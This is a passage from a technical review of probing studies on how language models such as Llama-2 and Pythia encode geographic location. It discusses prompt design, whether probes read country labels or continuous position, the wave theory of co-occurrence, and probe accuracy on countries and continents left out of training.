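Unlike the hint that a place is in the US, these regions differ from place to place, so they supply location information themselves. As a rough example, Italy covers about 300,000 km² and has a little over 100 provinces, so an average province has the area of a square about 53 km across. Places spread evenly over such a square have a north-south standard deviation of about 15 km. Even if the standard deviation for all Italian places were only 200 km, guessing the middle of the correct province would explain more than 99% of the variance. Real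 provinces are less compact, which lowers this percentage a little. A probe could therefore score very highly on these prompts without any information about individual towns.

One feature from De Sabbata and colleagues' sparse autoencoder was most active for places in Wales, but the prompts for those places included the word "Wales". Another was most active for places in north-eastern Italy and north-western England, and no prompt named either region. The second feature is better evidence that the model added geographic information that wasn't in the prompt, although it may have inferred the Italian region from the names of the provinces rather than the towns.

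In their prompts, the region comes after the place name. Mistral-7B-Instruct is a decoder, so its causal mask prevents the activation at the last token of "San Lorenzo" from depending on the province that follows. If they had read only that activation, adding the region would not have helped. Averaging over the whole prompt includes the region's own tokens and what the model computes once the region identifies which San Lorenzo the prompt refers to.

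When the region comes first, it is available at the place name, so names such as "Iowa's Dallas County" in the World dataset make the coordinates somewhat easier to decode. The scores of Chen and colleagues benefit in a similar way, because their prompts also named each city's district.

One way to measure how much naming the region in the prompt helps the probe is to run the same prompts with the place name replaced by a neutral word such as "somewhere", then fit a second probe. Any remaining accuracy comes from the region. Another way, which needs no new activations, is to calculate the correlation within each region instead of within each country.

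### Reading positions

The last token of the name, an average over the prompt, and a position in the model's answer contain different information, even at the same layer.

At the last token of a place name, a decoder has processed the whole name but not what follows, so the name could still continue. "New York" could be followed by "City", and "Washington" by "County". A comma or full stop would show that the name is finished. When Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the publication dates of news headlines, adding a full stop to each headline and reading the activation there improved R² notably, the only prompt change that did so. They suggest that the model stores a summary of a sentence at the full stop. They tested this only on headlines. The gain would probably be smaller for place names, because the last word of a headline may carry little information about the rest.

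An average over the prompt is harder to interpret. Suppose that a decoder's prompt consists of some fixed words followed by the name. The activations of the fixed words are then the same for every place, because the mask stops the name from affecting them. The average is

average activation = (F + N) / T

where *F* is the sum of the activations for the fixed words, *N* is the sum for the name's tokens and *T* is the total number of tokens. *F* contains no information about the place, but its share of the average shrinks as names get longer, which adds variation that has little to do with location. *N* includes tokens that the model processes before the name is complete. If the prompt continues after the name, the later words can draw on the full name and may add useful information.

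Averaging over tokens makes more sense for an encoder, where every token can draw on the whole prompt. Chen and colleagues averaged in both DeBERTa-v2, an encoder, and GPT-Neo, a decoder, which may have put GPT-Neo at a disadvantage. The last token of the name has no special status in an encoder, but Godey and colleagues used it there too, to keep their comparison consistent.

Chu and colleagues read the activation inside the answer, after the repeated description and just before the coordinates. The repetition partly makes up for the causal mask, because every token in the second copy can attend to the whole first copy.

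A probe at that point measures the answer the model is about to give as well as what it has recalled about the place. This may make latitude easier to decode, since it normally comes first in a pair of coordinates, but Chu and colleagues report a single error for both coordinates, so their results can't test this. If the model was about to give a wrong answer, the probe would pick that up too, even if an activation at the description contained better information.

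The wording may also have affected the comparison between the original and fine-tuned models. The prompt began with instructions from another task, which told the model to generate a description, but the question then asked for coordinates. Only the fine-tuned models had been trained with those instructions, which were used throughout their extra training, so this training could explain part of their lower error.

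### Using one prompt's probe on another

Gurnee and Tegmark created a new set of activations for each prompt, and their method fits a probe to each set. They don't report testing a probe fitted to one prompt's activations on those from another. Their result therefore shows that a linear probe can decode location about as well when the prompt includes a question as when it contains only the name, but not that the same probe would work for both.

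Putting a place name inside a question could change the direction that encodes latitude without removing any information. A new probe trained on the questions would then get the same R², while a probe trained on names alone would fail. To rule this out, researchers would have to keep the weights of the names-only probe fixed and test it on the same held-out names inside a question.

A poor score on this test could still have a harmless cause. Let *h*₁ be a place's activation for the name alone, *h*₂ its activation after a question, and *w* the weights of a probe trained on the first. The prediction under the question is

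w · h₂ = w · h₁ + w · (h₂ − h₁)

If the question changes every activation by the same amount, the last term is a constant and the whole map moves without changing shape. If the map moves 10 degrees north and the true latitudes have a standard deviation of 24 degrees, R² falls by 100/576, or 0.17, for example from 0.91 to 0.74. The Spearman correlation would not change. Subtracting each prompt's average activation before using the probe would remove the shift, and this requires no coordinates as long as both sets contain the same places.

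Indirect evidence from a single neuron suggests that part of the direction carries over between contexts. The "Europe" neuron in Llama-2-7B has weights similar to those of a probe trained on place names, and it also affects predictions in Wikipedia articles, which look nothing like a list of names.

A probe that worked across prompts would also help explain the effect of random tokens. Researchers could put many sets of random tokens before one name and see how its decoded position moved. A wide scatter around the usual position would point to noise, while a consistent move towards the middle of the map would suggest that the model was recalling less.

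### Prompts in other languages

The main coordinate studies used English prompts, and De Sabbata and colleagues list other languages for future work. The closest evidence on the effect of prompt language comes from research on other kinds of geographic facts.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, studied how models recall the capitals of countries in English, German, Dutch and French. To find where a model retrieves a fact, they used causal tracing, which compares a normal run of the model with one with corrupted activations. In Aya-23-35B, a multilingual model, the layers important for this retrieval were similar in all four languages.

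They also mixed the activations for an English prompt, "The capital of Canada is", with those for its Dutch translation. The model could still give the right capital from the mixture, with an accuracy that generally lay between those for the two languages. This fits a simple picture in which an activation is the sum of two parts:

activation = part for the fact + part for the language

If the same were true of coordinates, changing the language would add the same amount to every activation. A probe trained on English prompts would then produce a map of the right shape from Dutch prompts, though the map might be shifted. Subtracting each language's average activation would correct the shift.

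Other results suggest that English would keep some advantage. Schut and colleagues translated intermediate activations into the words they would predict and looked for English equivalents of the words the model then wrote. For Mandarin text, they found English equivalents for 41% of words in Aya-23-35B and 71% in Gemma-2-27B. This method is less useful for place names, since names such as "Ottawa" are spelled the same in English and Dutch. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) examines whether such findings reflect the models or the way researchers measure them. It adds up the probability of every token that could begin the answer in each language, instead of looking for one word.

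*Exploring Multilingual Probing in Large Language Models* (2024) comes closer to the experiment needed for coordinates. It fits linear probes at each layer of five models, using prompts in 16 languages, and compares the probes' weights between languages. One of its two datasets is about cities, but the probes sort items into classes instead of predicting coordinates. Comparing weights can also overstate the difference between two languages, because probes with quite different weights can make nearly the same predictions when many activation entries are correlated. Testing each probe on the other language's activations is more reliable.

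Translating a prompt often changes the place name as well as the question. For example, "Where is Cologne?" becomes "Wo liegt Köln?" in German. In Gurnee and Tegmark's experiment, adding a question made little difference to accuracy, but altering the name lowered it. The change from "Cologne" to "Köln" may well matter more than the change from "Where is" to "Wo liegt".

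## Country labels or continuous position: what the probe may be reading

A high R² on a random split shows that the activations contain enough information to place a name roughly correctly on the map, but not what kind of information. The model might represent only which country a place is in, or it might represent regions of several sizes, from continents down to districts, or something close to a continuous position. A probe could turn any of these into good coordinates for new names in countries that appear in its training data.

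### Three possible codes for location

Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledge that their probe may be reading country labels instead of position, which would be a flaw in their results. They expect a model to have a yes-or-no feature for each country that marks whether a place is in it, with the features' directions almost at right angles to one another. A probe could add these directions, weighting each by its country's latitude. The model would then represent countries but not space, and the probe would have learned the countries' locations from its training coordinates.

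Suppose a model has only three such labels, for France, Japan and Brazil, and a researcher trains a probe on the same number of places in each. The countries' average coordinates, in round numbers, are (47, 2), (36, 138) and (−11, −53). Let *f*, *j* and *b* be the three directions, each of length 1, and let *h* be a place's activation. With a weak ridge penalty, the probe learns

latitude = 24 + 23(f · h) + 12(j · h) − 35(b · h)

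The constant 24 is the average of the three latitudes, and each weight is a country's latitude minus that average. For Lyon, *f* · *h* is 1 and the other two products are 0, so the predicted latitude is 47. The same method gives a longitude of 2. The probe therefore places Lyon, Paris and Marseille at the same point near Bourges, in the centre of France, which is about 260 km from Lyon's true position. R² is still high because France is small compared with the distances between the three countries.

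Argentina is a country that was not in the probe's training data. Its label has its own direction, at right angles to the others, so all three products are 0 for a town there. The probe therefore predicts the overall average for every Argentine town, which is 24° north and 29° east, in the Egyptian desert.

Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that models represent position with a mixture of reference points at several scales, such as a continent, a country and a district, which they call a discretized hierarchical mesh. Suppose a probe is trained on places in Brazil, France and Japan, and each place has one direction for its country and another for its continent. Ridge regression penalizes large weights, so it splits Brazil's distance from the average position, in Egypt, equally between the Brazilian and South American directions. An Argentine town has only the South American direction, so the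 probe places it halfway between Egypt and Brazil, in the Atlantic just off West Africa. If the training data had nine South American countries in roughly the same position, the shared direction would get nine tenths of the distance, and the probe would place the Argentine town among its neighbours.

If the code is smooth, each place's activation contains its latitude along one direction and its longitude along another. A probe trained on the three countries would locate Argentine towns correctly and put them in the right order.

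| What the model represents | Prediction for Lyon | Prediction for Córdoba, Argentina, with no Argentine places in training |
|---|---|---|
| Separate country labels | Centre of France | Overall average of the training places |
| Hierarchy of regions | Centre of the smallest region that has a feature | Shifted from the average towards South America |
| Smooth position | Lyon | Córdoba |

A model could encode both sharp country labels and a blurred position. Testing the probe on countries left out of its training is the most direct way to tell which of the two it reads, but results from random splits can also help.

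### How much a country's average explains

Barenholtz measured how high a score country labels alone could produce. His country-mean predictor uses the true country of each test place and predicts the average coordinates of the training places in that country. It reaches an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, well above the 0.88 of Llama-2-7B. Differences within countries therefore account for only about 4% of the variance in latitude and 3% in longitude. A probe could match Llama's score without any information about where places lie within their countries.

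The table gives each result for latitude and then longitude, with the static vectors again averaged over the words in a name.

| | R² | Correlation within continents | Correlation within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.33 / 0.14 | 0.06 / 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.39 / 0.18 | 0.08 / 0.06 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.64 / 0.33 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.80 / 0.50 | 0.35 / 0.23 |
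| Country-mean predictor | 0.96 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0 / 0 |

Llama-2-7B's correlation of 0.80 for latitude within continents is not enough to show a detailed map, because the country-mean predictor reaches 0.92 while putting every place in a country at the same point.

The low correlations within countries are harder to interpret. Even with a smooth code, large errors would put nearby places in the wrong order. Suppose that each prediction is the true position plus a random error that has nothing to do with the country. If *w* is the share of variance within countries and *e* is the share the probe leaves unexplained, the within-country correlation should be roughly

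√( w / (w + e) )

If the code were smooth and its errors evenly spread, the within-country correlations for Llama-2-7B would be 0.50 for latitude and 0.45 for longitude, but the measured values are 0.35 and 0.23. For Pythia-2.8B, the expected values are 0.38 and 0.35, and the measured values are 0.20 and 0.12. For GloVe, the expected values are 0.26 and 0.24, and the measured values are 0.06 and 0.05. These gaps suggest that the probes rely heavily on country information or something similarly coarse. Llama-2-7B comes closest to the smooth code, and its correlations are clearly above the zero expected from country labels alone.

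Barenholtz also replaced each prediction with the average prediction for the place's true country, which removes all detail within countries. R² rose for every representation. For Llama-2-7B it rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the variation in its predictions within countries added more error than it removed. Some of the improvement comes from using the true country, though, because this also corrects places that the probe had put in the wrong one.

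### Where language models beat static vectors

Llama-2-7B's R² for latitude is 0.41 higher than GloVe's, and Pythia-2.8B's is 0.29 higher. Once a predictor has every country's average right, even perfect positions within countries would add only 0.04 to R². Most of the gain over GloVe must therefore come from putting places closer to the right country.

To find out how GloVe vectors, which are learned without a map, can predict coordinates, Barenholtz looked for words whose vectors are more similar to the names of places in one part of the world than in another. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "organising" and "centred", and names of western places were closer to the names of American universities such as UCLA and Purdue. Names of southern places were closer to "dengue" and "Madagascar". The strongest correlation between similarity to one of these words and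 latitude or longitude was about 0.45.

Country names are an important part of the signal, but far from all of it. Barenholtz removed the 20 dimensions that best captured 68 words for countries from the GloVe vectors, then refitted the probe. R² fell by 0.095 for latitude and 0.091 for longitude, compared with 0.032 and 0.055 when he removed dimensions for random words of similar frequency. Most of the original R² of about 0.5 remained. Removing dimensions for compass directions lowered R² no more than removing those for random words, so the probe doesn't depend on descriptions such as "northern".

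Static vectors also group cities by country. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* found that two cities in the same country have an average similarity of 0.51 in Word2Vec, compared with 0.24 for cities in different countries. Same-country pairs were more similar in every model in the study. This fits the country-label account but doesn't rule out a code for continuous position, because cities in the same country are also usually closer together.

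Newer models' answers show a similar gap between coarse and fine information. In *GPSBench*, Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 96.8% of coordinates but the right city for only 23.0%. Naming the exact city is a strict test, because a model with a position accurate to 50 km could still choose the wrong one of several neighbouring towns.

### Static vectors for identified places

Averaged word vectors don't distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Barenholtz's Wikipedia2Vec article vectors do, because each one represents the article on a specific place, whereas a language model has to infer the place from its name. The table covers the 5,984 test places for which he could compare all the representations.

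| | R² | Correlation within countries | Median error (km) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, averaged words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, averaged words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 |

The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B on R² and close much of the gap to Llama-2-7B. A probe can therefore reach a high R² without any processing of context, as long as something else identifies the place. The comparison favors the article vectors because the place names also come from Wikipedia. Barenholtz presents the vectors as proof that fixed word associations can support most of the probe's performance, not as a fair comparison with a language model.

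The median errors are the best evidence that language models add something. Llama-2-7B's median error is less than a third of that of the article vectors, and its correlation within countries is also higher. But a smaller median error can occur without finer detail within countries. Pythia-2.8B's median error is half that of the article vectors, though the two order places within countries about equally well, so Pythia must mostly be placing names closer to the right country.

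Llama-2-7B's median error is also still large, at 758 km, which is more than the distance from Paris to Marseille. The country-mean predictor's median error would be a useful comparison, but Barenholtz does not report it. Guessing a country's centre would never be wrong by more than about 200 km in a small country such as Belgium, but would often be wrong by more than 1,000 km in the United States.

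### Removing country from the activations

Barenholtz tested what language models share with static vectors by fitting a linear map from the static vectors to the activations and subtracting its predictions from the activations. This removed a third or less of the variance in the activations, but Llama-2-7B's R² fell from 0.88 to between 0.27 and 0.39, depending on the static vectors used. Removing the same amount of variance along random directions made almost no difference. However, static vectors and activations both contain country information, and this information might be all they share.

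He then removed country information directly, in four steps:

1. Represent each place's country as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that country's position.
2. Fit a ridge regression on the training places that predicts the activations from this list.
3. Subtract the regression's predictions from the activations of all the places.
4. Fit a new coordinate probe to what remains.

The subtraction removes nearly all of each country's average activation, but the ridge penalty leaves a small remainder. In both models, the removed part accounted for between a fifth and a quarter of the total variance. The table shows the results for latitude and longitude.

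| | Llama-2-7B, R² | Llama-2-7B, within countries | Pythia-2.8B, within countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.20 / 0.12 |
| Country removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.47 / 0.49 |
| Country and static vectors removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.37 / 0.34 |
| Country and random directions removed | 0.01 / 0.00 | 0.54 / 0.52 | 0.46 / 0.49 |

The sharp drop in R² is not strong evidence for the country-label account, because a continuous code for position would also produce it. If activations contained exact latitude and longitude, subtracting each country's average would leave only the differences within countries, and a perfect probe could then reach an R² of at most 0.04 for latitude and 0.03 for longitude.

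The correlation within countries is a better test. If the activations contained only country labels, nothing would be left after the subtraction and the correlation would be about 0. For Llama-2-7B it is 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Squaring these values and multiplying by the share of variance within countries gives about 0.01 for each coordinate, which is consistent with the tiny R². The activations of both models contain information about position within countries, not only country labels.

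Removing the country averages raises the correlation, possibly because the new probe has only the differences within countries to fit. The original probe was fitted to reduce the total squared error, nearly all of which depends on getting the country right. Weights that help to separate Chile from China may scatter towns within each country almost at random.

A hierarchy of regional labels could still explain the result. If Llama-2 has a feature for each US state, the new probe can map each feature to that state's position relative to the centre of the country. Many of the World names also include a state or province. Large countries have the most influence on the correlation, because their places lie furthest from the national average. A few dozen labels for US states, Canadian provinces and Russian regions might produce much of the 0.55. Separate correlations for each country would help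 test this, especially for small countries whose place names don't include a region.

Barenholtz also removed the part of the activations that GloVe's static word vectors could predict beyond country. Llama-2-7B's correlations then fell to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions barely changed them. Some of the ordering within countries therefore matches information in ordinary word associations, but most of it remains without that information.

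### How word statistics could produce a smooth code

Karkada and colleagues show that, in the wave theory described earlier, word associations alone can give even a simple static model a smooth code for position. Word associations are therefore not evidence for country labels over a map.

Their theory starts with how often two words occur close together in text. Let *P*ᵢⱼ be the probability of finding words *i* and *j* together, and *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ their separate probabilities. The normalised co-occurrence is

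Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

This is 0 if the words occur together as often as chance predicts, and positive if they occur together more often. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that models such as Word2Vec approximately learn the main eigenvectors of *M*, which are the patterns across the vocabulary that account for most of the structure in *M*.

The central assumption is that for places, *M*ᵢⱼ depends only on the distance between them. The pair Lyon and Geneva would then have the same value as any other two places equally far apart. If the places also form an evenly spaced grid whose opposite edges join up, the eigenvectors of *M* are waves across the map. Each wave adds a pair of numbers to the vector for a place at position *x*:

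√λ · cos(k · x) and √λ · sin(k · x)

up to a constant. Here *k* gives the direction and frequency of the wave, and λ measures its strength. When co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, long waves are the strongest and become the first principal components.

A linear probe can add these waves together to approximate a straight line. On an axis that runs from −1 to 1,

x = (2/π) · (sin πx − ½ sin 2πx + ⅓ sin 3πx − …)

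The first wave explains 61% of the variance in *x*, the first two explain 76%, and the first three explain 83%. The probe can therefore estimate position well from a few slow waves, even if no single direction in the vectors represents latitude.

Karkada and colleagues use this to limit the error of the best linear probe on the first *r* principal components. Let ε² be the squared error as a share of the squared coordinates, which equals 1 − R² when the coordinates are centred on zero. For a very large two-dimensional map,

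ε² ≤ (6/π²) / (√(r/π) − 1/√2)

The largest possible error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of components, so halving it takes about four times as many. It is 0.12 for 100 components and 0.07 for 300, which means an R² of at least 0.88 and 0.93 respectively. This limit applies to a probe fitted to every place on the grid, so it doesn't guarantee accuracy on a region left out of training.

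Real places do not meet all the theory's conditions. Towns are not evenly spaced, and the globe wraps around from east to west but not from north to south. The main version also assumes that *M* has no negative eigenvalues, but Wikipedia's word statistics give about as many negative as positive ones. Karkada and colleagues offer a weaker assumption that allows for this. Under that assumption, their predictions for months and years still match the waves' frequencies and relative strengths, but usually not their absolute size. The proofs cover static word vectors, and the extension to language models rests on experiments.

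For geography, those experiments used the names of the 48 contiguous US states. Karkada and colleagues built a theoretical model in which two states' names co-occur less often the farther apart the states' centres are, and compared its main components with those of real models. The match was good for word vectors trained on Wikipedia, the text embedding model EmbeddingGemma and Google's language model Gemma 2 2B. In each, the main components varied gradually across the country. For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers left out the first component because it mostly separated names with two tokens, such as "West Virginia", from the rest. They also chose the theoretical model's settings by eye. They plotted how co-occurrence falls with separation for months and years but not for places, so the model's central assumption still needs a direct test on geography.

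How often two places are mentioned together probably depends on national borders as well as distance. Strasbourg is a few kilometres from the German town of Kehl and about 400 km from Paris, but it surely appears with Paris more often than with Kehl in English text. If places in the same country co-occur more than their distance alone would predict, the vectors should contain both waves and steps at borders. Country labels and a smooth code for position could then come from the same word statistics.

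The theory also explains how a model could locate a village that rarely appears alongside any other place name. Karkada and colleagues deleted all co-occurrences between months from their data, and the word vectors still arranged the months in a circle. Other words that vary with the seasons, such as "ski" and "beach", were enough to restore the order. The researchers expect geography to work the same way. Two obscure villages could get similar representations because both appear with the same crops, surnames or rivers, much as GloVe's vectors for southern places are similar to its vector for "dengue".

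### Evidence from principal components

Country labels and waves should spread variance differently across the principal components of the activations. If a model had separate labels for 200 countries with equal numbers of places, each component would explain the same small share of the variance between countries. A probe would need about 100 components to explain half of that variance, whereas with waves it would need only the first few.

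Gurnee and Tegmark fitted probes to the largest components partly to check that their results did not depend on thousands of weights. Probes on a few components ordered places well but did not reach a high R². They argue that location must explain enough of the variance to appear in the top dozen components, and that this is evidence for an explicit representation of space.

This is evidence against equal, unrelated country labels, but it doesn't show that the code is smooth. The World names are concentrated in a few English-speaking countries, whose labels would appear among the first components and could put many of the places in order. A feature for a whole continent would have the same effect. Repeating the test with equal numbers of places per country would address the uneven country counts but not the possibility of continent features.

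Barenholtz's probes on 300 components are less informative. They keep almost all of Llama-2-7B's R², but his test places come from 273 countries and territories, so 300 components are enough to give each one its own label. The correlation within countries falls more, from 0.35 to 0.29 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.18 for longitude, so some of the finer detail must be in later components. Either short waves or labels for small regions would explain this.

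### When a smooth code looks like labels

Researchers sometimes find individual features that respond to one region, such as one for southern Italy that De Sabbata and colleagues found in Mistral. These features may reflect region labels or a hierarchy, but the method used to find them can also produce them by splitting a continuous representation of position into pieces.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied this for continuous concepts such as temperature, age and colour. A sparse autoencoder has to describe each activation with only a few active features. It can describe a curve by using the same small group of features everywhere and varying their strengths, or by giving each feature its own stretch of the curve, which they call tiling. They found that real autoencoders mix the two, often with several redundant features for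 the same stretch. So if the model encodes position smoothly, an autoencoder could produce a "southern Italy" feature even though the model has no such category.

Their results suggest how to examine a world map, though they did not test one. Features that tile a smooth code should overlap with their neighbours, even across borders, while a country label should be equally active throughout a country and inactive outside it. Researchers could compare pairs of towns on opposite sides of a border with pairs equally far apart inside one country. A jump in the decoded position between towns like Strasbourg and Kehl would suggest country labels.

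For comparison, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) give a clear example of a smooth code in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They distinguish presence-coding features, which indicate whether something is true, from value-coding features, which represent a quantity such as a coordinate. They trained a small network on the 1,000 most populous US cities to judge the direction from one city to another, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. The network never saw coordinates, but it could solve the task by subtracting one city's position from another's. A linear probe trained on some of the cities predicted the coordinates of the others with an R² of 0.98.

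Prieto and colleagues also checked that the network used those coordinates. Its accuracy was 97.9% with the full city vectors and 93.2% with only the coordinate directions kept. Removing only those directions reduced accuracy to 22.4%, about the same as guessing among four possible answers. The network's task required it to compare positions. A language model can often predict the next word after "Lyon" by representing only that the city is in France, so training may not push it as strongly to represent exact coordinates. Running the same removal test on a language model while it answers questions about directions between cities would show whether it uses a position or only a country.

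## Probes tested on regions they were not trained on

Nearly all the scores so far come from random splits, which are a weak test because almost every test place has training places close by, and nearby places resemble each other. They share a language, a climate, a government and many of the words that appear around their names. If the 31,700 World training places were scattered at random across the 135 million km² of land outside Antarctica, a test place would be 33 km from the nearest one on average. Real places cluster, so most test places are closer than that.

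A ridge probe benefits from training places in the same region as a test place, much as it would if it looked up the nearest one. If the researcher removes all German places from the training set, the probe has to rely on features that they share with places elsewhere. It is then not enough for the activations to identify a place as German, so the test measures how they relate Germany to the rest of the map.

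How hard it is to predict locations in a held-out region depends on which places remain in the training set. If Germany is held out, the probe still trains on places in Denmark, Poland, Austria and France, so it can interpolate, which means predicting a position among known ones. If the Americas are held out, most American towns are thousands of kilometres from any training place and west of nearly all of them, so the probe must extrapolate beyond the range it has learned.

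### Unseen countries, states and boroughs

Gurnee and Tegmark trained a separate probe for each country in World, leaving that country out of the training data and then testing on it. They did the same for each state in USA and each borough in New York City. The table gives the average proximity error when the training data include the region and when they don't. Each country, state or borough counts equally in the average.

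| Proximity error, region included → left out | World, by country | USA, by state | New York City, by borough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.071 → 0.170 | 0.144 → 0.192 | 0.331 → 0.473 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.068 → 0.156 | 0.144 → 0.189 | 0.319 → 0.470 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.071 → 0.164 | 0.121 → 0.188 | 0.262 → 0.433 |

For Llama-2-70B, the error more than doubles on unseen countries and rises by more than half on unseen states and boroughs. All the errors are below 0.5, the score for random guessing. Always guessing the middle of the map scores roughly 0.29, which is a fairer comparison, as it was for unseen kinds of place. A probe that could read only country labels would make that same guess for an unseen country. The errors for unseen countries and states are well below 0.29, so the probes use some information that carries over from one region to another.

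The errors for New York City are well above 0.29. The city has only five boroughs, so leaving one out of the probe's training data removes a large part of the city. The models also seem to have little information about most of the buildings, so the high errors don't show whether the models lack a map of the city or just don't know where its buildings are.

Larger models do little better on countries the probe was not trained on. The error falls from 0.170 with the smallest Llama-2 to 0.164 with the largest, and the middle size does best. In the USA, going from 7B to 70B reduces the error by 0.023 on a random split, where the probe is trained on other places in the same state, but by only 0.004 on unseen states. One explanation is that the larger model has better information about which state a place is in, which helps only if the probe has learned where that state is. In New York City, 0.040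 of the 0.069 gain from size remains on unseen boroughs, though even the best score is close to chance.

These averages mostly measure interpolation. World covers more than 200 countries and territories, most of which are small and have neighbours in the training data. The probe could fail completely on the United States, Russia and Australia without much effect on the average.

### Right direction, wrong place

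Gurnee and Tegmark also plotted the probes' predicted position for each unseen country and state, alongside its true position and the average position of the training places. The predicted centre of a country lies in roughly the right direction from that average, but its absolute position is wrong. They take this as weak evidence that the model has learned spatial features of its own, and that the probe has memorised how to convert them into degrees for the regions in its training data.

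A curved code for position would produce this pattern. In the wave theory of Karkada and colleagues, a probe recovers position by adding up waves that run across the map. Suppose the map has one dimension, *x*, that runs from −1 to 1, and the activations encode position only as sin(πx/2). A probe fitted by least squares on places spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 gives this wave a weight of 0.677.

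| True position | Within the training range? | Value of the wave | Predicted position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Yes | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | At the edge | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 0.75 | No | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 1.00 | No | 1.00 | 0.68 |

Within the training range, R² is above 0.999. Outside it, the wave flattens while the probe's weight stays the same, so the probe predicts 0.68 for *x* = 1, which is in the right direction but not far enough. For unseen places spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the predictions are in the correct order (Spearman correlation of 1), but R² is −0.32.

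Adding a second wave, sin(πx), shows how little the training places constrain predictions elsewhere. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the two waves have a correlation of 0.996, so many combinations of them fit the training places almost equally well. The best combination predicts 0.88 for the place at *x* = 1. A probe that used only the second wave would have an R² of 0.99 within the training range but would put that place at 0, the middle of the map. With real activations, noise and the ridge penalty would determine which of these probes was fitted.

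Gurnee and Tegmark chose the penalty by leaving out one training place at a time, and Barenholtz did the same in the continent test described below. This procedure favours penalties that work well close to known places. Leaving out whole countries instead would suit the task better and might lower the errors in both studies.

Other codes would also put unseen countries in the right direction from the average but too close to it. In the earlier example of a hierarchy of regions, the probe moved an unseen Argentine town only part of the way towards South America. Gurnee and Tegmark accept that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features could explain their result if the features don't follow country borders.

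The predicted order of places within an unseen country would be better evidence. If the probe relied only on a label for central Europe, it would put most German towns at nearly the same point. If it relied on a code that varies smoothly with location, it would keep Hamburg north of Munich even if it put the whole of Germany in the wrong place. Researchers could calculate the correlation between predicted and true coordinates within each unseen country from the probes' existing predictions.

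### Unseen continents

Barenholtz tested extrapolation more severely by training a probe on four continents and predicting the coordinates of places on the fifth. He repeated this until each continent had been held out. He calculated R² over all the predictions together, because the variance within a single continent is too small for a meaningful score. The table gives results for latitude and then longitude, with median errors in degrees. The language models' activations come from layer 19.

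| | Llama-2-7B | Pythia-2.8B | GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², random split | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.79 | 0.48 / 0.55 |
| R², unseen continents | −0.22 / −0.64 | −0.31 / −0.74 | −0.52 / −0.89 |
| Median error, random split | 3 / 8 | 5 / 13 | 12 / 34 |
| Median error, Africa unseen | 19.5 / 16.9 | 17.5 / 25.8 | 24.7 / 32.9 |
| Median error, Americas unseen | 26.6 / 152.5 | 18.9 / 142.3 | 19.1 / 141.9 |
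| Median error, Asia unseen | 6.5 / 70.3 | 9.0 / 63.2 | 12.0 / 76.9 |
| Median error, Europe unseen | 34.4 / 23.6 | 39.7 / 26.0 | 37.8 / 38.7 |
| Median error, Oceania unseen | 54.4 / 147.8 | 45.4 / 181.0 | 61.2 / 168.2 |

Every R² on unseen continents is negative. Llama-2-7B still has a slightly higher R² than Pythia-2.8B, but it is no longer consistently better, and each model has the smaller median error in five of the ten comparisons by continent. Static vectors for Wikipedia articles, which identify the exact place, have an R² of −0.03 for latitude, which is better than either language model's, and −0.68 for longitude.

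An R² of 0 is a harder target here than on a random split, because it requires matching an average position that includes the unseen continent. Removing a continent also moves the average of the remaining places away from it. If the continent contains a fraction *s* of all the places, then

distance from the training average = distance from the overall average / (1 − s)

The Americas have 31% of the places, so removing them makes this distance 1.44 times as long.

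Barenholtz doesn't report the score of a probe that always guesses the training average, but his counts of places allow a rough estimate. If the average longitudes are 20° E for Africa, 90° W for the Americas, 85° E for Asia, 10° E for Europe and 150° E for Oceania, such a probe would get an R² of about −0.65 for longitude, almost exactly Llama-2-7B's score. With similarly rough averages for latitude, it would get about −0.3, so Llama-2-7B's −0.22 might be a small but real improvement over guessing the average.

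Under the same assumptions, guessing the training average for a typical place in Asia would give a longitude error of about 94°. The actual errors are 70° for Llama and 63° for Pythia, so the probes move Asian places a quarter to a third of the way from that average to their true longitude. For the Americas, the same guess would be off by about 146°, and neither model does much better. Gurnee and Tegmark's finding that unseen countries lie in the right direction therefore doesn't seem to extend to the Americas as a whole.

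For Oceania, the guess would be wrong by about 155°. Pythia's error is larger, at 181°, which would put a typical Australian town in the Atlantic, between Britain and the United States. A plausible reason is that the probe, trained without Australia and New Zealand, associates English-sounding names with Britain or North America.

Flat coordinates add to the problem because they put the Americas at the western edge of the map. On a globe, the Americas lie between Europe and East Asia, and the probe was trained on both. Repeating the test with three-dimensional coordinates on a globe would show how much of the failure comes from the map's edges.

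### Interpolation and extrapolation

The two studies seem to disagree, since probes place unseen countries roughly correctly but misplace unseen continents. The studies measure accuracy differently and hold out regions of different sizes.

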